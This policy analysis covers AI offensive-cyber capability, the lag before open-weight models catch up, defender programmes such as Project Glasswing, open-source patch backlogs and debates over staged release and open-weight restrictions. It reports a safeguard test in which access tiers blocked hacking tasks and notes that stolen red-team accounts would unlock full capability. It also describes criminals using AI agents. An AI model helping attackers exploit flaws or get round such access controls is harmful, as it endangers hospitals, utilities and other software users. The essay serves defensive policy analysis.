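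Some effects of AI hacking capability may appear before models with that capability have open weights. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes "Black October", a rush of critical flaw disclosures that included one in GitLab, a software platform. The month got that name because the risks from AI hacking seemed to begin materialising then. Lambert wrote on 30 October, before Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Disclosed flaws are not attacks, and Lambert took the strain on security teams as a sign that people were fixing the problems. But attackers can use a published flaw against anyone slow to patch it, whichever model found it.

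### The AI 2027 security forecast

A more ambitious forecast dates from April 2025, a year before Mythos Preview. In the security supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Dean predicted the "hacking horizon" of the best internal models at the leading American and Chinese companies. A model's hacking horizon is the length of hacking task it completes half the time, measured by how long a top five-person team would take.

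Dean's figures also imply a lag, if the American horizon grows at a steady percentage rate between the forecast dates.

| Date | American horizon | Chinese horizon | American lead | Implied lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 50 minutes | 12 minutes | 4 times | About 11 months |
| December 2026 | 5 hours | 2 hours | 2.5 times | 6 months |
| December 2027 | 200,000 hours | 4,000 hours | 50 times | Under 3 months |

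The first two forecast lags have held up well. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models through most of 2025 and four to seven months in July 2026. The last row combines a very short lag with a huge gap in ability because Dean expected extremely fast progress in 2027.

Dean's forecast of hacking skill was too cautious on the one benchmark it used. It predicted that the best American model would solve all of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, by December 2026. Citizen Hacker lists Mythos Preview at 100%, which would mean this happened eight months early. For the end of 2025, Dean predicted scores of 80% for the leading American model and 50% for the leading Chinese one. CAISI's scores that November were 73.5% for GPT-5 and 40.0% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Those forecasts may still have been about right, because Dean allowed ten submissions per task and included unreleased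 models.

The time horizon forecast is harder to check. Dean's figures imply a horizon of about 67 minutes for February 2026, or about five and a half hours of labour for the team of five. The Lyptus study that The Decoder describes measured 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex, released that month, and 10.5 hours with a larger token budget. The five and a half hours falls between those measurements, but Lyptus used different tasks and timed individual experts rather than a team.

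Dean also assumed that AI would double the pace of AI research at the leading American company by December 2026. METR's estimate for Anthropic is close to this, although it measures how fast the models improve on well-specified tasks. The much larger horizons for 2027 depend on the research speed-up growing from 2 times to 1,000 times within a year, and nothing observed so far comes near that.

The scenario was less accurate about how capability would spread. Dean expected Chinese companies to merge and rely on a stolen American model. Instead, rival Chinese companies matched or nearly matched the spring's American models on their own, and published their own models' weights. Dean had expected Chinese developers to remain fairly open while they were behind, but focused on what the two governments would do with the technology rather than on what criminals might download.

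The theft Dean predicted isn't due until early 2027. At a security workshop in November 2024, 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state would most likely steal a leading American company's model weights before 2030. People who attend such workshops may worry about theft more than most experts do. In a second poll, in January 2025, ten participants gave an average chance of 47% that the American government would discover a 2027 theft within a month. If they are right, there could be no report of a theft in early 2027 even if Dean's prediction comes true.

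## What the delay is worth to defenders

If the usual lag holds, the first downloadable model that attacks networks as well as GPT-6 Astra does will arrive between January and April 2027. AISI calls this kind of delay preparation time, because some defenders can already use the best closed models. They can search their own software for flaws and fix them before attackers have an equally good tool.

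The delay is useful only if defenders get access to the better model and find the flaws that attackers would later find. Before the delay ends, someone also has to write a patch for each flaw, and whoever runs the software has to install it. A flaw stays open to attack until the patch is installed.

### Who got access and what they found

Project Glasswing began in April 2026 with about 50 partners. According to Anthropic, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

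Anthropic then widened access in stages. In June, it announced about 150 more partners, including organisations in power, water and healthcare (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In August, it added the newer Claude Mythos 5 to its code-scanning product and set up a $35 million fund for open-source security (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). In October, it let security teams apply for one of three levels of access (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

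The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing partners verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these have so far been rated high or critical. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey. There is no matching count of how many flaws the partners repaired.

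OpenAI opened its own programme for trusted defenders on 7 May. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes the part of its wider security effort, Daybreak, that is meant for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The security firm Trail of Bits assigns an engineer to each selected project for a week to check what the AI finds and help write the fixes. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs across 19 projects in the first week.

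Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws in public records also jumped at the 21 organisations it follows. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The rise continued in June, when the count was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before the Mythos Preview announcement.

The increase extends well beyond those organisations. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) counts 7,995 high or critical flaws published by all reporting bodies in November, about five times the monthly average for 2025. This wider count includes less reliable reports, so Epoch usually prefers the 21. Large vendors usually publish a flaw when they release the fix, so the increase is indirect evidence that they are fixing more flaws. Epoch acknowledges that some of the increase probably comes from greater spending and interest.

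### How many repairs are complete

Companies can repair their own code quickly. In the three weeks after Anthropic released its code-scanning product, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, to patch over 2,100 flaws. The volunteers who maintain much open-source software have been far slower. By 22 May they had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

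Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of its open-source work. A post on Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, preserves some of the dashboard's figures from May.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

Maintainers patched about 100 of these flaws a month between the two dates. At that pace, the remaining 4,458 would take almost four years.

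That overstates the work somewhat, because not every report needs a patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an independent check. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) says curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed only six, all of low severity. Maintainers also rate flaws as less serious than Claude does. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* says that, of the flaws both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

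VulnCheck, a security company that tracks exploited flaws, thinks the results are much worse than the dashboard suggests. It counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's detailed ledger, 15 more than in September. But the dashboard's count rose from 421 to 629 over roughly the same period, so maintainers are probably still fixing flaws, and the ledger may be incomplete.

According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a duplicate in the ledger is a bug that Anthropic itself found twice. VulnCheck instead treats the 1,654 duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. The 18 published flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them are better evidence for that concern. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), from a German technology site, accepts some of VulnCheck's criticism but says part of it misreads the figures. It adds that the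 ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix quietly in their own products.

Even by the dashboard's figures, 88% of the reported flaws have no known patch. Finding flaws is now much faster than fixing them, and in May several maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic said then that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably leaves out flaws that had not yet been patched.

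Sending engineers along with the reports seems to help. Trail of Bits' running tally lists 2,055 issues in 72 codebases, and maintainers have accepted patches for 472 (23%). The comparison with Anthropic's 12% is rough, since these projects applied to take part and may have had more time to spare. Two-thirds of the issues still have no patch, even though the programme was designed to write patches. AI can write patches too, but people have to check that they don't create new flaws.

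VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. It could equally mean that defenders fixed the flaws in time. The figure also excludes flaws that Anthropic has not yet made public.

### Why a patch can help attackers

A patch changes particular lines of code, so anyone can compare the old and new versions and work out what was wrong. This is especially easy with open-source software, because maintainers make their changes in public, sometimes before the new version reaches users.

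The attacker then has to turn that knowledge into an exploit. ExploitBench tests this skill by giving models the patch, and GLM-5.3's August result suggests that a downloadable model can already do a good part of this work. A patch therefore protects people who install it promptly but can increase the danger for everyone else by giving attackers a hint, and thousands of patches have been published since April.

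Attackers seem to be using such hints faster. IAPS cites data showing that the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its confirmed exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. The average covers only flaws that somebody exploited, so it doesn't show how long a typical flaw goes unexploited. If the data group flaws by disclosure date, the 2026 figure is also too low, because it leaves out flaws disclosed in 2026 that attackers will first exploit later. Even so, the time has probably fallen a great deal.

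Software users often take far longer than that to install a fix. In a 2024 survey of 150 organisations that run industrial equipment, only 15% installed patches monthly or more often, and in most sectors the usual interval was three months or longer. Network equipment can go unpatched for just as long. SonicWall released a patch for a serious flaw in its firewalls in August 2024, but at least 48,933 devices were still exposed and unpatched that December, according to research cited by SANS, a security training organisation. Ransomware groups were still exploiting the flaw the following summer.

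### Whether four to seven months is enough

How much the delay helps defenders depends on who has to fix the flaw. The table covers two hypothetical flaws, both found on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. One is in an online service whose owner fixes it in two weeks. The other is in an open-source component used in a factory. Checking and reporting that flaw takes a month, the maintainers need the 90 days that the industry normally allows before publication, and the factory installs updates every three months.

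| Stage | Online service | Component in a factory |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw found | 7 April | 7 April |
| Maintainer told | 7 April | 7 May |
| Patch ready | 21 April | 5 August |
| Patch installed | 21 April | As late as 5 November |

The service is safe more than three months before GLM-5.3 came out in August with an exploit-building score close to Mythos Preview's. The factory may still be exposed on the day TechNode reported that the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro were online. In practice, the factory would probably wait longer, because the maker of its equipment would first have to include the corrected component in its own update.

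So a lag of four to seven months is worth a lot to a company that runs its own software and can update it centrally, but much less to a factory, a hospital or a water company. In the industrial survey, 48% of respondents said they lacked the staff or expertise to patch more often, and 47% were worried about stopping their operations. Some old equipment gets no patches because its maker no longer supports it, so a longer lag would help only if the owner used the time to replace or isolate it.

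These organisations also got the better models later. IAPS noted in April that Glasswing seemed to leave out the big makers of industrial control equipment, such as Siemens and Schneider Electric. Power and water organisations joined in June, two months into the preparation time.

Volunteer-run software projects are short of people to fix flaws. OpenAI cites an estimate that open-source code underpins 70 to 90% of modern software, yet small teams with little money maintain many of the critical projects. Anthropic's $100 million in usage credits was mostly for large technology companies and other selected organisations. It also committed $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The credits pay for finding more flaws rather than for people to fix them. The $35 million fund from August may ease the shortage, but engineers still need time to learn an unfamiliar codebase.

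### The case for releasing closed models in stages

Anthropic argues that releasing a model like Mythos Preview to everyone at once would favour attackers, because an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw while defenders have many to fix. In May it said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing such a model. Giving defenders the model first at least lets them start fixing flaws early.

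The October programme shows how the stages can work. Anthropic ran 50 hacking tasks on Claude Opus 5.5 at different levels of access. With an ordinary account, the safeguards blocked every task at the first request. At the level for defensive work, they blocked 46. At the level for teams that carry out authorised attacks, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, as many as it did without safeguards. The safeguards therefore separate the levels well, but a criminal who stole one of these teams' accounts would get the model's full hacking ability.

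The main objection to staged release is that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the best tools, a role described in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). A security firm that they turn down is at a disadvantage against its competitors, and a small hospital may never apply. Staged release also does nothing about other developers' models, so it gives defenders at most the time those developers take to catch up.

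### Whether to restrict open-weight models

The best argument for restricting the most capable open-weight models is that a release can't be undone, while a government delay that proves unnecessary sets users back a few months. AISI calls the misuse risk from highly capable hacking models "persistent and irreversible". It also recognises the benefits of open weights and doesn't propose a ban. It favours combining several measures that cover how developers train, safeguard and audit these models and who gets access to them, though it admits that none of them guarantees safety.

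Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued against alarm in the week Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. People had given similar warnings about GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and the concern passed both times. He estimated that running a model of Mythos's size would cost about $10,000 a day, too much for most of the people who could download it. He also welcomed the delay before open models catch up, then estimated at 6 to 18 months, as a good balance between safety and openness.

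Lambert thinks the world can't depend on one private company to judge the security of essential infrastructure, and that open models nearly as capable as that company's make it easier for outsiders to assess the danger. Organisations might also adapt such models to protect their own software. If one country banned open models, developers elsewhere would keep developing them, and that country would lose its influence over the technology.

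The point about national bans has held up best. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so an American or British ban on publishing weights would not have stopped Moonshot from releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro. China's proposed export controls might have more effect. The argument about cost looks weaker than it did in April, because the chips needed to run a compressed copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro rent for roughly $1,700 a day. The delay has also been near or below the bottom of Lambert's range.

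Lambert had doubts from the start. The threat to computer systems was more tangible than the earlier fears, and Lambert acknowledged that it might make releasing models above some level of ability "morally grey". Much depended on how many flaws people could fix during a few months of private access, which nobody knew in April. By October, Lambert was publicly asking whether the original view had been wrong.

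The repair figures only partly show what a delay is worth, and they don't clearly favour either side. At 100 open-source patches a month, delaying a release by three months would allow time to fix about 300 flaws from a backlog of more than 4,000. That is a small benefit from a restriction that would be hard to enforce. But the same delay could let a factory complete one more round of updates, and large companies repair far more than 100 flaws a month. More money for maintainers would make any delay more valuable.

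### The case for spending on basic security

Uren argued in Lawfare in June that open-weight models had made the debate over restricting Mythos pointless, because expert users could already speed up much of their hacking with free models. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had just urged organisations to prepare. Uren calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and thinks governments should plan for a world in which everyone has a model as good as Mythos 5 on their desk.

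That world does not exist yet, because Kimi K3.1 Pro is still far too large for a desktop computer. For a hospital that takes six months to install a patch, the difference may not matter much. Uren's argument is less convincing for companies that can fix thousands of flaws in the meantime, since even temporary restrictions can help them.

Many basic security measures work even before a patch arrives. Requiring a second proof of identity at login makes a stolen password much less useful, whichever model the attacker has. Good logs help a security team notice an intruder who got in through an unknown flaw. The criminals who used AI agents in October relied heavily on known flaws and reused passwords, so measures like these would have helped against them.

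Experts have given this advice for years, though, and many organisations have not followed it. Uren admits it will be "a heavy lift". IAPS wants governments to fund some of the work, including finding and fixing flaws in critical open-source software, and to start a version of Glasswing for industrial equipment. It also wants them to use their purchasing rules to push suppliers to prevent flaws during development, since one fix at that stage can save thousands of customers from having to install a patch. In the United States, some existing support needs fixing first. IAPS reports that the two public databases defenders use to track flaws have had funding and operational problems, and it asks policymakers to restore money for the centre that helps state and local governments with cybersecurity.
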